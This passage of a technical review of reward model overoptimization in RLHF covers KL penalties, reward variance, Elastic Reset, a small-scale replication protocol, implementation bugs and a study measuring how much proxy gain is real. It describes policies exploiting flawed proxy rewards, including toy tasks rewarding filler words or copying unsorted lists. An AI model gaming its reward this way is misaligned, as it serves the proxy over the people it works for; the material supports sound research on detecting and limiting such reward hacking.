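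These results are reassuring only within the range of the samples. The highest of 16,000 draws from a normal distribution is about four standard deviations above the mean, and an optimal policy's average reward passes that level at a KL divergence of around 8 nats. Many training runs go further. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Finally, a proxy reward can be light-tailed even when its error is heavy-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

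Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true score would not explain the falls in true score that Gao and colleagues observed with reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because the features that inflate the proxy's scores also make responses worse. This happened in the three-response example, where the proxy overrated the worst response. Kwa and colleagues also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

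Dependence between a proxy's error and true value can do harm even when the proxy has no average bias at any level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other responses perfectly. Very high scores come almost entirely from responses in the middle group with large positive errors. Average true value therefore never gets far beyond 1, however strong the selection for proxy score. (The paper gives the limit under increasing selection as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) The example seems reasonably realistic, since a real reward model's errors are unlikely to be equally large for every kind of text.

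### Why an accurate reward model can be slow to train against

A low gold reward can result from slow training, even when the proxy is right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still produce very slow training. The paper defines accuracy as the proportion of pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the gold reward. Accuracy therefore ignores how far apart the scores are, but a policy-gradient update depends on those gaps. For example, dividing every score by 100 keeps the ranking but makes the update a hundred times smaller.

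Reward variance is the variance of the proxy's scores over the current policy's responses to one prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for any given gain in reward, proxy or gold, grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies their lower limit on the training time by 10. Low variance shrinks both the gradient and the higher derivatives, so the gradient cannot recover quickly. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The inaccurate model only needs to give one good response a much higher score than the rest.

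For their experiment, Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, RLOO and a public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores while keeping their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a low variance. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the trained proxies, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. (All the rewards were on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.)

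The perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, some proxies worked better than the original gold reward, whose variance was 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so they are weak evidence of how accuracy and speed are related in general.

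Variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models, the best reward model varied by policy. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not show matching gains.

These results concern speed more than the eventual peak. In longer runs, gold reward under the trained proxies levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. A comparison after a fixed number of steps can therefore make a good but slow reward model look bad. The choice of β also affects the comparison. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy gains s²/β in proxy reward, so halving s without changing β cuts the gain to a quarter.

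### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with KL penalties of several strengths. Stronger penalties made the KL divergence level off, and the gold reward levelled off with it. But at any given divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only limited how far the policy diverged, so they compare its effect to early stopping. They add that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

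The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, probably because it discourages changes that add divergence without increasing the reward. The policy then gets closer to the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence, but that need not help the gold reward. In the example with one overrated response in 1,000, the optimal policy at 3.6 nats has about twice the proxy gain of best-of-100 (6.5 compared with 3.2) but less than a third of the gold gain. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

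*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an October 2026 study of policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, appears to find that the penalty helps more. By the end of 600 training steps, the gold reward had fallen from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations of the starting models' scores at β = 0.001, and by at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05.

Both findings can be true because Gao and colleagues ask whether the penalty changes the gold reward at a given KL divergence, while the fall from the peak depends on the divergence at which the run stops. Three runs on the earlier example curve for reinforcement learning, which peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20 nats, illustrate the difference.

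| KL divergence at the end of the run | Final gold reward | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 1.22 | 0 |
| 15 nats | 1.78 | 0 |
| 60 nats | 1.40 | 0.39 |

A stronger penalty could make the 60-nat run end at 15 nats, which would remove the fall without changing the curve. An even stronger penalty could make it end at 2 nats, which would also avoid the fall but give the lowest gold reward of the three. A small fall is therefore no evidence that β was well chosen, since a policy that never changed would show no fall either.

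The sweep is weak evidence. The paper smooths the gold curve before measuring the fall, because the highest of many noisy points overstates the true peak. In simulations with no real fall, the smoothed measure still averages about 0.02, so the results at the two larger values of β are indistinguishable from zero. The run at β = 0.001 was exploratory, and the other two settings had one seed each. The main runs, all at β = 0.005, had falls between 0.00 and 0.10, a range that includes the 0.067 from the weaker penalty. The fall shrinks as β grows, as one would expect, but these runs are not enough to establish how quickly.

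The paper attributes the absence of a large fall to the penalty's limit on drift. But its policies reached a KL divergence of 112 to 261 nats from the reference by the end of the main runs, while OpenAI typically saw a decline begin at about 10 nats. These totals are not directly comparable, because KL divergence adds up over tokens and the paper's responses were often several hundred tokens long. Still, at β = 0.005 the penalty can hardly have kept the policies close to the reference in absolute terms.

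If the penalty only selects a point on the curve, its advantage over early stopping is practical. Early stopping works only if somebody measures the gold reward during the run and notices the peak. With a penalty, the policy tends to settle where the penalty for another nat of KL divergence would equal the gain in proxy reward, so the exact number of steps matters less. But somebody still has to choose β so that this point lies near the gold peak, and nobody can locate that peak from the proxy reward.

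### How drift and clipping affect the guarantees

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses a penalty closer to the one that implementations compute. Some implementations clip each response's log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme values do not dominate the average. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between the penalised proxy reward measured on a finite sample and the true objective, which uses the gold reward and the exact KL divergence. Their bound is the sum of a sampling error, a reward-shift error and a clipping error.

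Reward shift means that the reward model learned from one distribution of responses and now scores another. The policy's average error equals the average, over the training distribution, of the error times the ratio of new to old probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

C · √L,

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and C² is the average squared probability ratio over that distribution. A small error in training can therefore become a large one when the policy favours responses that were rare in the training data.

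C grows very quickly with drift. If the training responses came from the reference policy, C is at least exp(KL/2), and for the optimal policy with normally distributed rewards it equals exp(KL). The theory assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1. With a root-mean-square training error of 0.1, the bound passes 1 by 4.6 nats at the latest and is uninformative beyond that point. The bound gives a clear reason to worry about drift, but it cannot guarantee a policy's quality at the divergences that RLHF runs commonly reach. Preference data collected closer to the current policy would reduce C, which is one argument for gathering fresh labels during training.

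Unlike the sampling error, the clipping error does not shrink with more samples. With τ = 10, a response with a log-ratio of 30 incurs the same penalty as one with a log-ratio of 10, so the program is using a different objective. A larger τ reduces this mismatch but makes the estimate noisier. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for balancing the two. A small increase in τ raises the sampling bound in proportion to 2βα, where α depends on the number of prompts and responses, and reduces the clipping error in proportion to β times the fraction of responses outside the range. The best threshold therefore clips a fraction 2α of the responses.

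For 1,000 prompts with four responses each and 95% confidence, α is about 0.07, so the rule clips the most extreme 14% of log-ratios. With 100,000 prompts, it clips 1.4%. The rule is meant for evaluating a fixed policy, and the paper treats choosing τ from the same sample as a heuristic. Relying on the rule during training against a learned reward would be risky, because once a response is beyond the threshold, making it more likely doesn't increase its clipped log-ratio. The penalty therefore weakens for text that the reference policy almost never generates.

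### Resetting the policy

If a penalty mostly changes where a run stops, a different training path might produce a better curve. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues tried moving the policy back towards its start at intervals in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023). Their method keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At each reset, it replaces the policy with that average and sets the average back to the initial model. The policy loses some reward and much of its drift, then usually regains the reward faster than it drifts again. With PPO, the value network keeps its weights through each reset, which helps the policy recover.

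The clearest test was a translation task that measured drift directly. One model translated French into English, and another translated the English into German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the English in between could degrade. The researchers scored both with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations:

| Method | Final German | Intermediate English |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
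| No KL penalty | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the gain in German without losing any English relative to the frozen translator. In a test with GPT-2 on film reviews, it scored slightly higher than PPO on sentiment (0.611 versus 0.596) and drifted slightly less. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to answer technical questions, PPO reduced the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset left it at 11.0%. Elastic Reset also raised that model's average reward more than PPO did (0.96 versus 0.81).

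Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold reward model, so they could not test whether resets reduce overoptimization. They mostly measured the trained reward, along with signs of lost ability in language or programming. The same limitation applies to their sweep of PPO's penalty on the film reviews, in which a larger β gave a better trade-off between reward and drift but slowed training. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty improved the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold curve unchanged. A practical weakness of the method is that users have to decide when to reset. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

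*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers an explanation for why resetting the reference policy, rather than the policy itself, led to a higher true reward. If similar responses have similar true quality, a reward model that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. Mistaken high scores should therefore often lie on sharp peaks of the learned reward. Resetting the reference policy led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

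The paper replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient, which directly favours flat regions. In RLHF runs, this produced higher win rates than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. Flatness at the start of training means slow progress, as Razin and colleagues showed, but at the end it may mean that the policy has avoided a fragile peak. The paper's proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas tokens are discrete, and it covers only errors at sharp peaks. A proxy that consistently overrates longer answers has no sharp peak to avoid, so the method might do little against this error.

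## Building a small-scale version of the experiment

Gao and colleagues ran their experiment on OpenAI's own models, but anyone can now repeat it with open language models and public reward models, on hardware ranging from a laptop to a machine with four data-centre GPUs. The right size depends on the question. A larger experiment is more realistic, but more can go wrong unnoticed.

### Four sizes of experiment

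The smallest version needs no language model. An experimenter can calculate the best policy at any β from a list of possible responses, each with a reference probability, a proxy reward and a gold reward, as in the three-response example. This is enough to answer questions about the objective, such as whether a certain kind of reward error can make gold reward fall.

It is also a good test of a training loop, because the formula gives the right answer in advance. The test replaces the language model with three adjustable numbers that set the three probabilities, and trains them on the example's proxy rewards at β = 1 with a plain policy gradient. The third response's probability should reach 0.12. With K3 in the loss, it will settle at 0.62 instead, and with K1 in the loss, which applies no penalty, it will approach 1. A larger version, with a vocabulary of ten tokens and responses of four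 tokens, has 10,000 possible responses, which is still few enough to list. It also tests the code that adds up log-ratios across tokens.

The next size up uses a real but very small language model and rewards that a short script calculates. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built six toy tasks for SmolLM2-135M, an open model with 135 million parameters. Each task has a reward for doing the task and a bonus for an unwanted behaviour. The policy trains on the sum, which is the proxy reward, and the task reward alone is the gold reward. In one task the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1, and each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1, up to a total bonus of 0.3. In another task the model has to sort a list of numbers but can earn nearly as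 much by copying it unsorted.

The two tasks differ in how much the bonus conflicts with the task reward. Filler words do not prevent a correct answer, so the task reward can stay high while the bonus grows. A copied list is usually not sorted, so the policy has to give up one reward to get the other, and gold reward can suffer. In each task, the bonus is unavailable on about half the prompts, which have a feature the model can learn to recognise. When Ward and colleagues made that feature too subtle in the sorting task, the model copied the list on every prompt and never learned to sort.

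Toy tasks can show how quickly a policy finds a known flaw and how β changes that speed. The starting model already showed the unwanted behaviour in 0.3% to 14.7% of responses, depending on the task, so the tasks can also be used to study the effect of the starting rate. They can't show how often such flaws arise, because the researchers adjusted the tasks until ordinary training led to frequent exploitation. They also contain no learned reward model, so they can't show what errors one would make.

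To study overoptimization of a learned reward model, the proxy has to be trained on comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm for the gold scores. Their set-up largely follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which explains that the gold model should be much larger than the proxy to imitate the gap between human preferences and what a finite network can capture. An experiment of this size can test whether gold reward rises and then falls under a learned proxy, and how the curve changes with the proxy's size and data. The policy is small enough to train many times, and Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for nearly every method.

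Policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters write better and longer answers, so they are suited to studying which habits a proxy rewards and whether an outside judge agrees with the gold model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the most thoroughly documented example, takes its policies and proxies from three model families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2) and uses the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward.

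| | Exact calculation | Toy tasks | Small policy, learned proxy | Larger policy, learned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Three responses | Ward and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues | *Rent-Seeking Language Models* |
| Policy | A list of probabilities | 135M | 410M | 1B to 1.7B |
| Proxy | A list of scores | Script | 70M or 160M | 1B to 1.7B |
| Gold reward | A list of scores | Script | 7B | Two models of 8B |
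| Labels | None | None | 1,000 instructions per round | 3,000 to 80,000 pairs per proxy |
| Training steps | Until it settles | 500 to 2,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Seeds | One is enough | 3 | 8 (4 for one method) | 3 in the main runs |
| Cost | Seconds on a laptop | — | — | 30 to 35 A100-hours per run |

Step counts are not comparable across columns, because the number of responses per step can differ greatly. In the last column, each step used 64 prompts with eight responses each, so a full run sampled about 307,000 responses.

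The project behind that column used about 1,280 A100-hours, mostly for reinforcement learning. Training all 39 proxy reward models took 33 of those hours, less than one hour each, and scoring the best-of-n samples took 67. At those rates, a reduced version with one policy, three proxies and nine reinforcement learning runs would need a little over 300 A100-hours.

### A protocol

The following steps work for either of the two larger designs. The numbers come from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* and are a reasonable place to start.

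1. Split the prompts. Remove duplicates and divide the rest into separate sets: 20,000 for reward modelling, 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation.
2. Fine-tune the starting model on example responses. Keep a frozen copy as the reference policy, and start the policy from the same weights.
3. Sample pairs. Let the SFT model write at least two responses to each reward-modelling prompt.
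4. Label the pairs with the gold model, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Set about 5% of the pairs aside for testing, preferably from prompts that the proxy will not train on.
5. Train several proxies that differ in random seed and in the number of comparisons, for example 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000. Measure each one's accuracy on the held-out pairs.
6. Put all the scores on one scale. Score the SFT model's responses to held-out prompts with every reward model, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and keep those constants for the rest of the experiment.
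7. Run best-of-n with up to 256 samples per evaluation prompt, and plot proxy and gold reward.
8. Run reinforcement learning at several values of β, with at least three seeds each. Include one run with no penalty or almost none.
9. At every evaluation, record proxy reward, gold reward, sequence KL, response length, entropy and the share of responses that hit the length limit.
10. Compare samples from the start, the gold peak and the end with a judge from an unrelated model family, and read some of them.

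The researchers dropped any pair whose gold scores differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which removes the hardest comparisons and raises the held-out accuracy measured at step 5. Comparisons between proxies are also unfair if one proxy is more accurate than the others. With 20,000 pairs, the Qwen proxy reached 86.6%, against about 79% for the other two families. To compare the families at similar accuracy, the researchers retrained the Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered its accuracy to 79.5%.

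Best-of-n comes first because it tests the proxy without the problems that reinforcement learning can introduce. The gold curve should rise, though it may not bend down by n = 256. If it doesn't rise, the proxy has learned too little to justify a 30 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run against it.

For step 8, the formula for normally distributed rewards gives a rough idea of which values of β to try. If the scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the best policy sits at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²):

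| β | KL at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats |
| 0.2 | 12.5 nats |
| 0.1 | 50 nats |
| 0.05 | 200 nats |

Values spread like this should put some runs before the gold peak and others after it, if the runs are long enough to settle. The main runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used β = 0.005, for which the formula gives 20,000 nats, but they stopped below 300. The normal approximation is unreliable that far out, but the gap suggests that the number of steps, rather than the penalty, determined where those runs ended.

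Evaluations need to be frequent at the start of training. In a pilot for the same study, the researchers wanted to compare the policy with best-of-n below 4 nats of KL, but the policy passed 4 nats before the first evaluation. They had to repeat the run with an evaluation every ten steps. Evaluations also need enough prompts. If the change per prompt has a standard deviation of 1, the average change over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.045, so a fall of 0.1 is only just distinguishable from noise, even when every evaluation uses the same prompts.

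Recording entropy takes almost no extra computation, since it is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own samples and the program already computes those log-probabilities. A steep fall in entropy means that the policy is producing a narrower set of responses.

The judge at step 10 should compare each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour one position. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used two Gemma 4 models as judges, and each chose the same position both times for 15% to 17% of pairs. They agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of test pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. A judge like this can confirm a large change in quality but not a small one. An extra check using 2,100 calls to a commercial model cost only 29 cents.

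### Why sequence KL depends on response length

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ log [π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)].

The sequence KL is the sum, over token positions, of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over the policy's samples. No term is negative, so the total generally grows with the number of tokens. A policy that averages 0.2 nats per token has a sequence KL of 10 nats over 50 tokens and 100 nats over 500.

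Response length often changes during training, and sequence KL changes with it. In one set of runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens, which would almost quadruple the sequence KL even if the drift per token stayed constant. On a reward–KL curve, the policy would seem to be moving away from the reference faster, even though only the length of its responses had changed.

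Dividing the KL by response length helps when comparing tasks, but it can hide a large change. If a trained policy differs from the reference only in its first few words, and those words decide whether it answers or refuses, the KL per token will be close to zero in a long response. The records should include the sequence KL and the average length, which can be used to calculate the KL per token. The program must also leave out the padding that fills out shorter responses in a batch, or the total will be wrong.

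### Early attempts and their bugs

The first small-scale attempts had no gold model, which made their runs hard to interpret. In *BabyStories*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained two GPT-2 models, with 125 million and 774 million parameters, from scratch on about 100 million words. For each of 100 prompts, two students picked the best and worst of four stories, which gave five comparisons per prompt and 500 in total. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then ran PPO for about 208 hours.

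One graduate student rated the resulting stories from 1 to 10. The small model's grammar score fell from 7.84 to 6.82 and its creativity score from 6.11 to 5.66. The large model's grammar score stayed about the same, and its score for consistency with the opening of the story rose from 3.94 to 4.48. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RLHF may need a model of a certain size. But the small model's stories had become long and repetitive, which could just as well be due to overoptimization against a reward model trained on only 500 comparisons, or to unsuitable settings. One rater and one pair of models are too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

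Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, took a more careful route. They reproduced the Reddit summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size, and wrote down more than 20 details that affect the result. Several of them could easily pass for an effect of training:

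- The end-of-text token and the padding token must be different. Many programs use one token for both. Fine-tuning ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop, and its responses run on.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must be off. Otherwise the same text gets a different log-probability each time, the KL estimate becomes unreliable, and PPO's probability ratio doesn't start at 1.
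- The reward model's score is valid only at the end token, where it was trained. In one example, the first token of a summary scored −4.87 and the end token scored 0.65.
- A response with no end token has no valid score, so the program gives it a fixed reward of −1.

Under the last rule, a policy could gain by never finishing its response. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward models so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but they also print examples from an SFT model that score −3.4 and −4.0, well below the fixed reward of −1. Their policies did learn to finish, but the fixed reward should be lower than anything an ordinary response gets.

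They also tried dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation (reward whitening). The summaries became shorter and a GPT-3.5 judge rated them lower, but the ratings differed little between summaries of equal length. If length had not been logged, the change would have looked like a loss of quality.

### Fifteen runs in sixteen GPU-hours

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) shows that the full pipeline can take little compute. It applies supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO to five models (Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million) on each of three datasets, which are TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles). All fifteen combinations together took about 16 GPU-hours on two RTX A6000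 GPUs.

The preference pairs needed no labels from people or a gold model. The preferred response in each pair was the original text, and the rejected one was a damaged version, either cut off mid-sentence, with its sentences shuffled, or replaced with text from another example. PPO then ran for 250 steps with 32 responses each, or 8,000 responses per run, compared with about 307,000 in the larger design. The low cost therefore partly reflects very short training.

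Haque and colleagues identify three faults that stopped PPO from working at this size. The first involves LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. With some versions of the standard software, the adapter from supervised fine-tuning loads frozen. The program then samples responses, scores them and calculates a loss, but the policy never changes. To fix this, they merge the adapter into the model, use the merged model as the reference policy, and attach a new adapter for PPO.

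The second fault is low numerical precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16, so a log-probability of −10.02 becomes −10. PPO exponentiates the difference between two log-probabilities to get a probability ratio, which magnifies any error. In models below 200 million parameters, the researchers saw ratios of more than a million within the first few steps. Rounding the final log-probabilities would change a ratio by only a few per cent, so most of the error probably built up earlier in the calculation. Using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO fixed the problem, and the extra memory use is manageable at this size.

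The third is collapse into incoherent text, when very large rewards push the policy towards responses that the reference model would almost never write. To prevent this, they whiten the rewards and clip them at three standard deviations, skip any small batch whose average probability ratio is above 5, and restore the last good weights if any weight becomes infinite or undefined. The last measure catches only numerical failure, so it will not detect a policy that writes nonsense with finite weights.

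The fixes were tested on Pythia-70M with TinyStories. With the adapter frozen, the reward didn't change. With the adapter unfrozen but no reference model, training failed on the first small batch. With all the fixes, training completed 250 steps. The reward fell slightly in that run, by 0.075, so the test shows that the program runs but not that the training works.

Two details in the paper's description are odd. The KL controller's target is 6 nats per token, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for a whole 24-token continuation, or 0.25 per token. A policy would have to be almost unrecognisable to reach 6 nats per token, so the controller would keep lowering β and the penalty would shrink towards zero. The paper also defines PPO's ratio relative to the SFT model, whereas PPO normally uses the policy that sampled the batch. If the code does the same, clipping limits the total drift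 from the SFT model, which might be why the policies changed so little.

### Does a perplexity of 20 predict success?

From these runs, Haque and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when PPO is worth trying. Under this rule, PPO can work if the SFT model's perplexity is below 20 and the reward model's signal is informative enough. The number of parameters should not matter in itself. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

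Their results allow a direct test. Each cell gives the SFT model's perplexity, followed by the change in proxy reward after PPO:

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4, −0.08 | 70.3, −0.19 | 115.1, −0.06 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5, +0.24 | 29.4, −0.20 | 53.5, +0.04 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5, +1.36 | 16.2, −0.26 | 25.4, −1.04 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0, +0.23 | 18.8, −0.19 | 24.4, +0.02 |
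| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3, +0.72 | 12.7, 0.00 | 16.7, +0.27 |

None of the seven models with perplexity above 20 gained more than 0.04 in reward, which fits the rule. Of the eight models below 20, five gained reward and three, all trained on CNN/DailyMail, gained nothing. The gains are statistically significant only for Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M on TinyStories, and SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103. Low perplexity may therefore be necessary for a reward gain, but it isn't sufficient.

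The choice of text predicts the outcome about as well as perplexity does. All four fluent models on TinyStories improved, and none of the three on CNN/DailyMail did. Gains don't fall steadily as perplexity rises, as the paper says they do, since the worst result by far is at a perplexity of 25.4 and the model at 115.1 hardly changed. Any threshold between 18.8 and 24.4 would fit the table as well as 20 does, because no model falls in that range. Pythia and SmolLM2 also divide text into tokens differently, which affects perplexity per token, so one threshold can't mean quite the same thing for both.

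The second condition could explain the CNN/DailyMail failures if the reward model for news articles was uninformative. But the rule has no threshold for how informative a reward model must be, so any failure can be blamed on this condition afterwards. Each reward model's held-out accuracy and best-of-n curve would have made the condition testable. A reward model that has learned to detect shuffled sentences may be of little use for training a policy that never shuffles them.

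A larger limitation is that the proxy is the only measure of success here. The reported win rates, such as 59.9% for Pythia-410M on TinyStories, are calculated from the means and standard deviations of the same reward model's scores. No judge compared any responses, so these runs can neither show overoptimization nor rule it out. The SmolLM2-360M run on Wikitext-103 hints at why this matters, because the reward rose significantly while word overlap with the reference text dropped from 0.206 to 0.141. Less overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse writing, but checking would require a gold model or a judge.

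The significance tests also account only for variation between the 200 prompts. Each combination ran once, so nobody knows how much the results would change with another seed.

### Telling a bug from a weak model from overoptimization

A disappointing final score can have any of these causes, but the logs usually look different. Bugs tend to show up early, often before the policy has learned anything:

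| What the log shows | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| KL stays at exactly zero | Frozen weights | Compare the weights before and after an update |
| KL is not zero, or PPO's ratio is not 1, before the first update | Dropout, rounding or a padding error | Score the same text twice with both models |
| The average log-ratio stays below zero | Sampling settings that the log-probabilities ignore | Sample at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded |
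| Nearly all responses reach the length limit | The model never learned to stop | Look for the end token in the fine-tuning data |
| Proxy reward falls steadily from the first step | A wrong sign, or a score from the wrong token | Run the three-response test |

The third row follows because a KL divergence can't be negative. The average log-ratio equals the divergence only if the samples come from the same distribution as the log-probabilities. Many programs sample at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, or exclude unlikely tokens, and then the average can go below zero.

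If the program passes these checks and the reward still doesn't change, best-of-16 sampling from the starting model helps locate the problem. With normally distributed scores, the best of 16 responses is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for its prompt. A very small gain in proxy reward therefore means that the policy's responses to each prompt all score about the same, which leaves reinforcement learning little difference in reward to learn from. If proxy reward rises substantially but gold reward doesn't, the proxy is the problem. If both rise and reinforcement learning still achieves nothing, the learning rate or the number of steps is more likely to be at fault than the models.

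A run must first learn before it can show overoptimization, so gold reward should rise before it falls. The fall should appear in several seeds, and a judge that had no part in the training should also prefer the earlier responses. Proxy reward alone can badly mislead. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues reached a KL of about 50 and 85 nats and earned a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Since these summaries had at most 53 tokens, 85 nats is at least 1.6 per token. The Qwen policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reached a higher total KL, up to 119 nats, but their responses averaged at least 420 tokens, so their KL was less than 0.3 nats per token.

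One further run, with the policy trained directly on the gold reward and everything else unchanged, can show whether a problem comes from the training loop or the proxy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, this raised the final gold reward to 2.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.67 for the same policy trained on the proxy, so the loop and the policy could achieve a higher gold reward than they did with the proxy. If gold reward falls even when the policy trains on it, the proxy can't be the cause, and the next things to check are the code and the settings.

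## What overoptimization looks like in small models

In some small-scale runs with a gold model, gold reward levels off while proxy reward keeps rising, and the responses stay readable. In the others, gold reward collapses and the policy ends up writing strings of fragments. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* provides the best evidence on the milder outcome and also examines how its policies earned the extra proxy reward.

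### A plateau in gold reward

The study trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, each against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. It used the OLMo models only in best-of-n tests. The training comparisons for all the proxies came from one pool of 111,515 pairs. The three model families each generated an equal share of the responses, so no proxy was trained mainly on its own family's text. The two proxies used in reinforcement learning both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, so a difference in overall accuracy can't explain why the policies learned different habits from them.

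To measure how much of a policy's proxy gain was real, the researchers defined a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

Both gains are in standard deviations of the SFT models' scores. If proxy reward rises by 2.0 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gold gain. An index of 0 means gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, and an index above 1 means gold reward fell below its starting value.

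After 600 steps, the Qwen policy had an index of 0.41 with the Qwen proxy and 0.43 with the Llama proxy. The Llama policy's indices were 0.61 and 0.66, respectively. Gold reward did not collapse in any combination. In one Qwen run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Two Gemma 4 judges compared the final responses of the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy with those of the SFT model and preferred the policy's on about 67% of prompts, so training had improved the responses overall.

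Noise in a proxy's scores can raise the index above zero even when the policy hasn't exploited the proxy. Both proxies' scores correlated with gold reward at about 0.71. If their errors were pure noise, a gain of one standard deviation in proxy score would bring a gain of about 0.71 standard deviations in gold reward, for an index of roughly 0.3. Best-of-n at 4 nats gave values between 0.24 and 0.37, about what noise alone would produce. The final values under reinforcement learning are higher, and for the Llama policy about twice as high, which suggests that the policies also exploited systematic errors. The paper attributes the Llama policy's higher values to a weaker starting model that had less real quality to gain, but it did not test this explanation.

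### What the policies learned

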